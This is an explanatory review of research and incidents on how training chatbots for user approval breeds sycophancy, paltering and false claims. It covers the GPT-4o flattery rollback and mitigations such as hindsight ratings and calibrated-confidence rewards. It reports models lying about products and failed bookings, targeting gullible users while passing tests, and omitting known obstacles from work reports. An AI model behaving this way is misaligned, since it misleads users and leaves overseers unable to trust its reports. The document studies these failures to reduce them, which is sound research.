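Some of the trained assistant's misleading answers contained no false statement. The assistant might tell a customer that a fund has historically shown strong returns and leave out the high risk. Philosophers and psychologists call this paltering. Liang and colleagues had a language model label each response for paltering and three other faults, then estimated how much each fault reduced the value of the customer's final choice.

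Paltering became almost twice as harmful to customers after training: its estimated effect went from −0.49 to −0.89 on the researchers' scale of customer benefit. The harm from unsupported claims hardly changed (−0.58 before and −0.53 after). A developer who penalised every false sentence might therefore get more paltering and leave customers no better off.

The labels for these faults are less reliable than the figures for false claims about a product. When Liang and colleagues asked people to label responses, they agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. The language model matched the majority verdict 70 to 90 per cent of the time, but that verdict is a less reliable standard when individuals disagree so much.

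Training also had much smaller effects outside the shopping scenarios. Paltering rose by a reported 57.8 per cent in those scenarios, 7.9 per cent in a broader test covering 100 kinds of assistant, and 4.1 per cent on political questions. The trained models came from the same earlier project as the shopping scenarios, which probably explains much of the difference. The results suggest that training a model for satisfaction in one setting also makes it more misleading in others, but to a lesser degree.

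### A small minority of users can be enough

Williams and colleagues also studied what happens when most users reward good behaviour. In one task, simulated users described a harmful temptation, such as drug use, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Most rated it highly for good advice. A minority, whom the researchers called "gameable", preferred encouragement to give in to the temptation.

Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still giving appropriate advice to everyone else. It could use background information about each user to distinguish the two groups. In the main version, this information included hints that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, but the result also held without those hints.

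This removes a protection that earlier parts of the argument relied on. If 98 out of 100 raters prefer the truth and the model must give everyone the same answer, it gets the most reward by telling the truth. But a model that can recognise the other two raters will get more reward by telling them the falsehood they prefer and telling everyone else the truth.

Paid raters are less exposed to this kind of targeting because the model usually has no information about them and can only exploit weaknesses that many of them share. Williams and colleagues note an exception when raters write their own prompts, because the conversation then contains information about them. This is another reason to have some people write the prompts and others rate the answers.

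Targeted behaviour is also hard to detect. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a standard test for toxic language. Many scored about the same as the original model, even when all of the simulated users in training had been gameable. When only 2 per cent had been, the trained models scored no differently from the original. These tests don't include the user details that trigger the behaviour.

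The main limitation is that no real users took part. The researchers chose situations in which bad behaviour would earn good ratings, and they admit that one of their four tasks was unrealistic because simulated users who followed harmful advice had a good experience and then rated the chatbot highly. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to find and exploit such rewards, but not how often real users offer them. The researchers repeated the training with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and problematic behaviour again increased sharply, so the result is not limited to one small model.

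### Training for warmth

Training on approval could also reduce accuracy without anybody rewarding a false statement. Cheng's team found that people rating personal advice preferred emotional validation, so training on their ratings could make a model's style warmer. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found that training for a warmer style reduced accuracy.

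The researchers took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations with chatbots and rewrote each reply to be warmer while keeping its content. They fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten pairs, without using ratings. They then tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

Warmth training increased errors by 7.4 percentage points on average. The rise was 8.6 points for medical questions, 8.4 for common misconceptions, 5.2 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for general knowledge. The original models had error rates between 4 and 35 per cent, so the relative increase was often large.

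The difference grew when users seemed vulnerable or mistaken. Without any personal context, the warm models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when the user stated a false belief and also expressed an emotion.

A control experiment makes it unlikely that fine-tuning alone caused the extra errors. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. The warm models gave shorter replies, but most of the increase in errors remained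 after adjusting for length (7.0 points).

The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). Both its abstract and the preprint's give the increase in errors as 10 to 30 points. In the preprint, the average increase was below 9 points on each of the four tests, so the larger figures presumably come from particular models or from questions that included an emotional or mistaken remark.

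These results show that warmth can reduce accuracy, but they don't show that training on approval produces this kind of warmth. Testing that would require training a model on actual ratings and checking whether it became both warmer and less accurate. The researchers also made every reply in the training data warmer, whereas ratings would favor warmth less uniformly. Instructing two of the models to be warm, without further training, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

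### Bias from an automated judge

Replacing human raters with an LLM judge does not remove the problem if the judge's instructions favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and asked Claude Opus to write a scoring rubric for each. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

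The researchers also produced a rubric for the opposite of each value. They then trained 40 copies of Llama 3.2 3B, one for each rubric, and one more copy with a neutral judge. Training compared several answers to the same prompt and reinforced those the judge scored above the group's average. They then measured inappropriate agreement, the share of responses that failed to challenge a claim when they should have.

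| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasised the supportive value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasised its opposite | 36.93% |

The study's main result is an average gap of 2.95 points in inappropriate agreement between supportive rubrics and their opposites. Emphasising a supportive value raised inappropriate agreement by only 2 points compared with a neutral judge, but all 20 supportive rubrics produced more of it than their opposites. The gap was largest for supportiveness itself (5.98 points). The average gap grew from 1.66 points after 500 training steps to 2.95 after 1,000, so longer training might have increased it further.

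Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values for those most likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. When they picked 20 values at random, the effects went in both directions. The result therefore shows that well-meant instructions can teach a model to agree too readily, but not that automated judges generally do so. It also suggests that developers can guard against this by reading a rubric before training to check whether it discourages corrections. The reasons behind thousands of human choices are much harder to inspect.

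### When optimising for approval improves truthfulness

Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model for Claude 2 and found mixed effects on three kinds of sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy is giving a text more praise because the user likes it. Answer sycophancy is a change in accuracy when the user suggests an answer. Mimicry sycophancy is repeating a user's mistake, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet.

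Best-of-N selection from up to 32 answers by an earlier Claude model reduced both answer and mimicry sycophancy. With the same reward model, however, feedback and mimicry sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The two tests started from different models and used different prompts, so the method may not be the only reason mimicry changed in opposite directions.

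Best-of-N selection also helped when the model generating the answers was instructed to agree with users' misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 answers to each misconception and used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best. The selected answers were more truthful than the model's usual ones, but for the hardest misconceptions about 75 per cent still agreed with the user. A perfect judge would have reduced that to about 25 per cent, presumably because none of the answers generated for the remaining misconceptions was truthful. The reward model therefore selected a truthful answer for only about a third of the hardest misconceptions that had one.

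Training on approval can also improve accuracy when the truth is good news. In the simulated shop, the share of correct answers rose from 87.5 to 97.8 per cent when the product had the feature the customer wanted. The training data rewarded a positive answer, which was also the correct one.

The effect on overall accuracy therefore depends on how often the truth is pleasant. The shop assistant gained 10.3 points of accuracy on products with the feature and lost 36.1 on products without it (from 61.9 to 25.8 per cent). By these figures, training would improve average accuracy if more than about 78 per cent of the products had the feature and the assistant always had that information. A developer whose test questions mostly had pleasant answers could see accuracy rise while the assistant became far less reliable about bad news.

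### Comparing the experiments

The table shows what each experiment rewarded and how truthfulness changed. The measures are too different for a direct ranking.

| Experiment | What the training rewarded | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Predicted approval, or passing simple tests | Correctness barely rose; false-positive rate up 18 to 24 points |
| Williams and colleagues | Thumbs-up from simulated users | Learned to report failed bookings as successful |
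| Liang and colleagues | Users' immediate satisfaction | False claims about products up 56 to 64 points |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Imitation of warm replies, with no ratings | Errors up 7.4 points |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Scores from a judge with a supportive rubric | Inappropriate agreement up 2 points compared with a neutral judge |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude 2's reward model | Some forms of sycophancy rose and others fell |

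The clearest damage occurred where a false answer was more pleasing than the true one and the person or program giving the reward could not easily check it. The theory of hidden errors predicts this, but the pattern also reflects the experiments' design, since researchers created the shop and the booking service to make honesty and approval conflict. Claude 2's reward model was trained on a broad mixture of ordinary conversations, where the two conflict less often, and its effects were correspondingly mixed.

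None of these researchers trained a model released after 2024, even in the two studies published in 2026, which used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. The numbers are therefore a poor guide to how much approval training would change a current chatbot, particularly one also trained extensively on checkable problems.

Some models also now start from a lower rate of inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 released models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.2, on prompts like those they had used for their small trained model. The rates ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent, which puts the small model's 38 per cent towards the top. If a supportive rubric shifted the odds by the same factor in a model that agreed inappropriately only 1 per cent of the time, the rate would rise to about 1.1 per cent. A reward as lopsided as the one in the simulated shop would multiply the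 odds by 16, raising the same model's rate from 1 per cent to about 14.

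## What happened in deployed chatbots

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people too much. This is the clearest public case of a commercial chatbot becoming more sycophantic after a company added user ratings to its training. Most of what outsiders know comes from two OpenAI accounts: *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, written in the week of the withdrawal, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed on 2 May.

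### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Besides complimenting users, the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) cites a Reddit user who said ChatGPT had backed their decision to stop taking a medicine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg test in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

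By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions a company places ahead of every conversation), which quickly softened much of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's description of how its models should behave), and appeals to users. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

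A simple version with two signals shows how this could happen while the primary signal stays in place:

combined reward = primary reward + w × feedback reward

Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.3 above an answer that endorses the user's mistake, while user feedback scores the endorsement 0.5 higher. As in the earlier examples, the base policy endorses the mistake 30 per cent of the time and β is 0.1. After training, the endorsement rate is about 2 per cent when w is 0, 14 per cent when w is 0.4, and 54 per cent when w is 0.8. The two signals cancel out when w is 0.6, and around that point a small change in w has a large effect.

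The same arithmetic explains how changes can look harmless one at a time. If the correction leads by 0.15 and each of two changes reduces that lead by 0.1, either change alone leaves the correction ahead, but both together put the endorsement ahead. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI had four kinds of evidence before the launch.

- **Offline evaluations**, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of those used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy.
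- **Safety evaluations** could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests of hallucination and deception more to follow progress than to stop a release.
- **A/B tests**, in which a small number of users got the new model, suggested that people liked it.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

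The company went with the users' approval despite a few testers' unease, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B tests were a weaker check than they seemed. They measured side-by-side preferences, usage patterns, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had added the clicks to the training reward. A model trained to get more thumbs-up clicks should do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers haven't improved.

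It is less clear why the trial went well but the release went badly. OpenAI's first account suggests that people's reactions change over time, so an answer that pleases someone today may annoy them after a week of similar answers. Another possible explanation is that the average rating hid a very unhappy minority. If 90 users in 100 are slightly more pleased and ten are appalled, the average may rise even as those ten post screenshots all over social media. OpenAI has not released the trial data that could distinguish between these explanations.

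### What OpenAI said about the cause

The second account is longer than the first and more cautious about causes.

| Claim | How firmly OpenAI made it |
|---|---|
| The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic | Stated as fact |
| OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback, and the model became insincerely supportive "as a result" | Stated as fact in the first account |
| The changes together weakened the primary reward signal | "We believe" |
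| Each change contributed | "May have played a part", as an early assessment |
| User feedback amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | In some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

A few days after its first account of the episode, OpenAI listed user feedback as one of several possible causes of ChatGPT's sycophancy. People who cite the episode as proof that thumbs-up data was the cause are relying on the first account. The accounts also differ on how new the use of this data was. OpenAI first described it as a regular part of how it teaches its models, but later called the April thumbs-up signal an addition. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the clicks in some other way.

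The episode is also better evidence about social sycophancy than about false statements. OpenAI mostly described undue support for people's feelings and plans, and it gave no figures for factual errors before and after the update.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary that calls OpenAI's first explanation "paper thin", points to reports of ChatGPT reinforcing people's delusions well before the April update. Its author thinks the update made this much worse but would like to know how often it happens.

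OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block releases over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It planned an optional early testing phase and said it would give more weight to expert testers and announce even subtle changes. In the first account, it also promised more personalisation and said it would revise how it uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

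Neither account contains a commitment to stop training on user feedback. Even a measure of long-term satisfaction would miss mistakes that users never discover.

### When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

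People who complained about GPT-5 may have missed being flattered, but they also had other reasons to object. OpenAI had reported at the launch that, on prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 per cent with GPT-4o to less than 6 per cent with GPT-5. But GPT-5 also differed in many other ways, and users complained that it was curt and that OpenAI had changed, without warning, a tool they relied on. The model they wanted back was also not the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn.

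OpenAI said it restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work over and preferred its conversational style and warmth. The company also made GPT-5 friendlier that August and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. If that is right, a chatbot can be made at least somewhat warmer without more flattery. But the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained for warmth made more factual errors, which is a reason to doubt this.

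If people were attached to GPT-4o because it was familiar, the attachment should fade as they get used to the replacement. The share of users still choosing GPT-4o, 0.1 per cent, seems to fit that explanation, but it understates the attachment because only paying customers could still choose the model. If one user in 20 pays, 0.1 per cent of all users is 2 per cent of those who had the choice. A group that small could also have been equally devoted from the start, so the figure doesn't show that attachment faded.

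Warmth and familiarity probably explain more of the reaction than a taste for flattery. The evidence for this is weak, because users may experience agreement as warmth and describe it that way. A cleaner test would give former GPT-4o users two equally friendly chatbots, only one of which corrects users' mistakes, without telling them which is which.

### What developers measure in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all claimed progress against sycophancy, but they have not used the same test. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, according to a fact-checking entry titled *R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment* (2026). The company used Petri, a tool in which one language model holds test conversations with another and a judge model scores them. Google said in November 2025 that Gemini 3 was less sycophantic, but its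 announcement included no figure.

OpenAI's drop from 14.5 to below 6 per cent is a reduction of more than 58 per cent. Comparing this with Anthropic's larger figure means little, because the prompts, judges and older models all differ. A relative reduction also doesn't show how often the new model is still sycophantic. An 85 per cent reduction leaves a rate of 3 per cent if the old model was sycophantic in 20 per cent of test conversations, but 0.3 per cent if it was sycophantic in 2 per cent.

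Even one company's figures are hard to compare over time. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the flagship model OpenAI released in September, warns readers generally not to compare its scores with those in earlier cards, because the company's policies, graders and datasets change. Many of the prompts are also deliberately difficult, so the error rates don't describe ordinary use.

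No heading in the card's chapters on model safety, hallucinations and alignment mentions sycophancy. The most closely related tests cover emotional reliance among users under 18 and deceptive behaviour, such as how the model handles a broken search tool. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the emotional reliance tests. Anthropic likewise groups related topics under user wellbeing. The executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes results on usage policy, wellbeing, bias and integrity together as "broadly comparable" to those of Claude Opus 5.

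OpenAI tests Astra for factual errors "in cases flagged by users", and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists the same test for two smaller models. The test uses real problems, but users can flag only what they notice, and Marcoccia and colleagues found that people with access to a mostly wrong AI became much more confident in their answers. The test will therefore contain too few attractive falsehoods, though graders may catch some if they check the whole answer and not only the flagged part.

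Some of the most important behaviour may fall outside both categories. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a finding from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that the company's newest models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra was. The card has a section on "blocker deception". Leaving out a known obstacle resembles the false booking confirmations that Williams and colleagues got from models trained on simulated thumbs-ups. But approval may not have been the cause here, because an automated check that looks only at the finished work could reward the same omission.

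### Less flattery, more errors

An October 2026 update offers the best direct comparison, because OpenAI ran two versions of the same model through the same tests. On 29 October it changed GPT-6 Luna, which serves ChatGPT's free and Go plans, to give shorter answers with less flattering language. According to Infobae, the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI gave figures for answer length and its health tests but showed the error rates only in a chart.

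| | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

Some of these differences are small. The new MentalHealthBench score had a standard error of about 0.97. If the old score was equally uncertain, the 3.05-point drop is about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, so the decline is probably real, but the evidence isn't overwhelming.

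The update suggests that sycophancy is an unreliable proxy for factual error. Both rose in the warmth experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, but in this update OpenAI tried to reduce sycophancy and factual errors increased. The shorter answers or some other part of the update may have caused the increase. It is also unclear how much sycophancy fell. Infobae cites the news site Mixed, which pointed out that OpenAI's release note gave no sample conversations or comparative results on tone. Engadget's *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI did not claim to have eliminated sycophancy.

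### What a user profile does

Chatbots can also become more agreeable after training, because of text the company adds before the user's question. Many assistants store facts about a user and insert them into later conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this affects 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4.

The researchers wrote 3,298 messages, each from an invented user with a detailed biography. Each message contained a claim or self-assessment that might lead a chatbot to agree. Every model answered the same messages under conditions that varied the text placed before each message. A matched profile was one paragraph about the message's invented user, and a mismatched profile described someone else. The researchers compared how often the models agreed inappropriately.

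| Material placed before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Matched profile | +6.97 |
| Matched profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| Matched profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long conversation with an invented user, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Mismatched profile | Little change |
| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

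Without any added material, the rate of inappropriate agreement was roughly 22 per cent, averaged over the three kinds of user in the balanced design. A matched profile increased that rate by about a third. The rate rose in all 14 models, but by very different amounts, such as 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase was almost the same for high-stakes messages (6.99 points) as for medium-stakes ones (6.94).

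The user's manner mattered more than the profile. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 per cent of messages from users who seemed open to it. Models may therefore be least likely to correct the users who most need it.

Each model was the same with and without the profile, so a change in training can't explain the difference, though training may have made the models sensitive to profiles. A profile may also make a doubtful claim look better supported, for instance by describing the user as a nurse. Some of the increase would then reflect misplaced trust in the user's expertise.

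OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. The new results suggest that memory can increase sycophancy, at least when a profile fits the question closely and comes immediately before it. They don't show how often this happens in practice, because the users were invented and a real chatbot's memory may be sparse, out of date or irrelevant to the question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers could leave the profile out when a task calls for factual correction.

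### Agreement inside the model

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied what happens inside three small open models when a user's opinion changes their answer. They chose science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user suggested a wrong answer.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. The researchers took the internal activity from a run without the user's opinion and copied it, one layer at a time, into a run with the opinion, to see which layers would restore the correct answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, while the model settled on an answer only from layer 17 onwards. A small group of attention heads, components that move information from one part of the text to another, carried the opinion. Disabling a few of them removed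 most of the sycophantic agreement and hardly affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the other two models, more heads carried the opinion.

Eight of the top ten heads were the same when the researchers switched from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", without proposing an answer, different heads suppressed the model's original response. A repair aimed at stated opinions might therefore leave a chatbot just as likely to give way when a user merely questions its answer. A repaired model's accuracy on questions without a user opinion also can't show whether it would still follow a user who is right.

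This work shows how finished models produce agreement but not how they learned to, because Chen and colleagues used versions that developers had already trained to follow instructions. If the same heads played the same role before that training, it would suggest that the models learned to pick up a user's opinion from ordinary text, and that later training at most changed how strongly that opinion affects the answer.

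### What outsiders can establish

Anyone can send the same questions to two versions of a chatbot and measure whether one flatters more. Cheng and colleagues' audit of 11 models shows that such tests can cover many products. But a company usually changes several things between versions, including the training data, the rewards, the system prompt and the memory, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the difference. Once the company withdraws a version, outsiders often can't test it.

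In the experiments on training from user feedback, researchers controlled the reward and could identify its effect, but they used small models and mostly simulated users. The GPT-4o update involved a real product and real clicks, with no comparison model that differed only in the feedback reward. The two kinds of evidence agree, which makes it more plausible that user feedback contributed to the model's sycophancy in April 2025, but they can't show how much.

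Public incidents are also a biased sample of what goes wrong. People noticed the GPT-4o update because the flattery was crude. If an update had taught ChatGPT to invent slightly more convincing details, users might have rated it higher and not complained. The absence of a similar scandal over factual errors is therefore weak evidence that approval training has not increased them.

OpenAI could settle much of the argument about its own case by retraining the April update without the thumbs-up reward, keeping everything else the same. It could then run both versions through its sycophancy and factual tests and publish the results.

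## Tests of ways to keep approval from rewarding falsehood

Developers can help raters spot errors, collect ratings later, reward truth directly, or correct the model itself. Delaying ratings produced the most encouraging result in tests with real people. Participants regretted 23 per cent of their decisions with a chatbot trained on delayed ratings, compared with 64 per cent with one trained on immediate ratings. Correcting a model to resist mistaken users may also teach it to ignore users who are right.

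### Written critiques

A second language model can act as a critic, reading the question and answer and listing any faults it finds for a human rater to read before scoring the answer. A reminder to think about accuracy only directs the rater's attention, but a critique also supplies information the rater may lack.

OpenAI researchers ran the early experiments. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that people noticed about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes a critic model trained on programs into which people had deliberately inserted bugs. Reviewers preferred its critiques of naturally occurring errors to those of paid human programmers 63 per cent of the time. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a rater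 to reject a correct answer, but people working with the critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone.

If an LLM judge replaces the human rater, it may not recognise a corrected answer as better. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, inserted errors into answers to difficult technical questions and asked models to improve them, with or without feedback about the error. The larger of two models fixed 95.6 per cent of the errors with feedback and 86.3 per cent without. In cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the error, a strong LLM judge comparing the two versions chose the corrected one 54.6 per cent of the time.

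When the complaints came from real conversations, the judge chose the corrected version in only 34 per cent of such cases. That figure is less reliable, because another language model labelled which versions had fixed the problem, and its labels agreed only weakly with a human annotator's. The judge did not see the complaints in these comparisons. Showing them to the judge might help, but users' complaints can be wrong, and a judge that always followed them would reward sycophancy.

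In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Quan Cheng (2026) proposes asking raters what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. He argues that factual errors can be checked one at a time, whereas "better" mixes accuracy with tone, length and agreement. The paper reports no experiments. Raters can only report errors they notice, so the earlier finding that an assertive tone hides errors from them applies to this method too.

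### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and a person who knows less than they do picks the winner. Debate is meant to make a false claim harder to defend by giving an opponent a reason to expose it.

Parrish and colleagues found in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) that people did about as well without the debaters' arguments as with them. Later experiments had better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), human debaters who had read a long story argued before judges who had not. The judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing from a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

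Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had neither the story nor the arguments. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' experiment, which used questions from the same reading dataset and found that training a model to win approval led people to accept more wrong answers. But their evaluators read an argument for one answer, with no opponent to point out its flaws. Khan and colleagues also marked which quotations came from the story, so a debater could not pass off an invented one as genuine.

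That advantage shrinks when the debaters have no extra information to reveal. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models as judges and got mixed results on tasks where the debaters and the judge had the same information. Debate is also slow, and it is less helpful for advice questions with no correct answer. These experiments measured how well people or models judged answers, but did not test whether training a chatbot on the resulting ratings made it more truthful.

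### Rating advice after its consequences are known

A satisfied customer may change their mind when the product arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), who built the simulated shop described earlier, therefore collected ratings after the customer learned how the purchase turned out.

An immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and the chatbot's answer can change that expectation. In simplified form:

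immediate rating = average value of the outcome, according to the user's beliefs after reading the answer

hindsight rating = average value of the outcome, according to a source the answer cannot influence

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but the shop has none. Buying a television with 8K would be worth 1 to them, buying one without it −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K, and the customer is 90 per cent sure this is true, buying it seems to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest answer leads the customer to buy nothing, which is worth 0. By the Bradley-Terry formula, about 69 per cent of such customers would prefer the false answer. Once they know the truth, the purchase is worth −1 to them, and only about 27 per cent would prefer the false answer.

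Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. After each conversation, a simulated customer decided what to buy, and a language model acting as a "world model" predicted the outcome. A simulated evaluator saw the outcomes before choosing between two conversations. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice.

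Two hundred people then tried the shopping chatbots in ten scenarios. Half used a version of Llama 3 8B trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants asked about products, decided whether to buy one and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements and could keep or return it. Everyone then rated the chatbot again.

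| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (maximum 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

Participants who used the first chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, which scored 0. Yet they were about as satisfied at first as those who used the second. An A/B test that recorded only the first rating would have found almost no difference between the two chatbots.

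Llama 3.1 70B provided the ratings that trained these chatbots and also served as the world model. People evaluated the chatbots only after training. The study therefore shows that people benefit from a chatbot trained on simulated hindsight, but it does not show whether real users' delayed ratings would work as well.

Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. On a set of hallucination tests where higher scores are better, the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.43, and the version trained on hindsight 0.50. Sycophancy changed much less, from 0.685 in the original model to 0.667 after hindsight training.

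Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so their second ratings couldn't penalise a chatbot for wrongly talking them out of a suitable product. Training on such ratings might therefore make a chatbot too pessimistic. Telling people about the options they rejected would help, but outside a simulation, perhaps nobody knows how those options would have turned out.

Liang and colleagues argue that the world model doesn't have to be perfect, because the chatbot can't gain by misleading users if its answer has no effect on the predicted outcome. This removes the reward for creating false hopes, but the chatbot can still be rewarded for false answers when the world model is wrong. If the world model predicts that a useless remedy will work, the simulated patient will recover and the chatbot will earn a good rating for recommending it. Outcomes are also much harder to predict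 for a career change than for a purchase with a list of required features.

### Rewarding true claims and honest confidence

Where an answer key exists, developers can reward correctness instead of approval. Programs can check a number or a piece of code, but a biography contains many claims, some true and some false. A factuality reward breaks such an answer into claims, checks each against a reference such as Wikipedia, and favours answers with a higher share of supported claims. Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used automatic checks like this to build preference data. Their model's rate of factual errors was 58 per cent lower than Llama 2 Chat's in biographies and 40 per cent lower in answers to medical questions.

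Such a reward depends on the reference being complete and correct. It also can't detect paltering, because every sentence in a misleading answer may be true.

A different approach rewards the model for saying how likely its answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and used this reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

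Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term, known as the Brier score, penalises both confident mistakes and correct answers given with too little confidence.

Suppose an answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 100 per cent, its average reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If it states 30 per cent, the penalty averages 0.21 and the reward averages 0.09. A model that reports its true chance p of being right receives p² on average. This is highest for the answer most likely to be correct, so the model can't increase its reward by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. Damani and colleagues prove that this result also holds for some other scoring rules, but not for the common logarithmic one. Logarithmic penalties have no upper limit, so a surely wrong answer with zero confidence can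 receive a higher average reward than the answer most likely to be correct.

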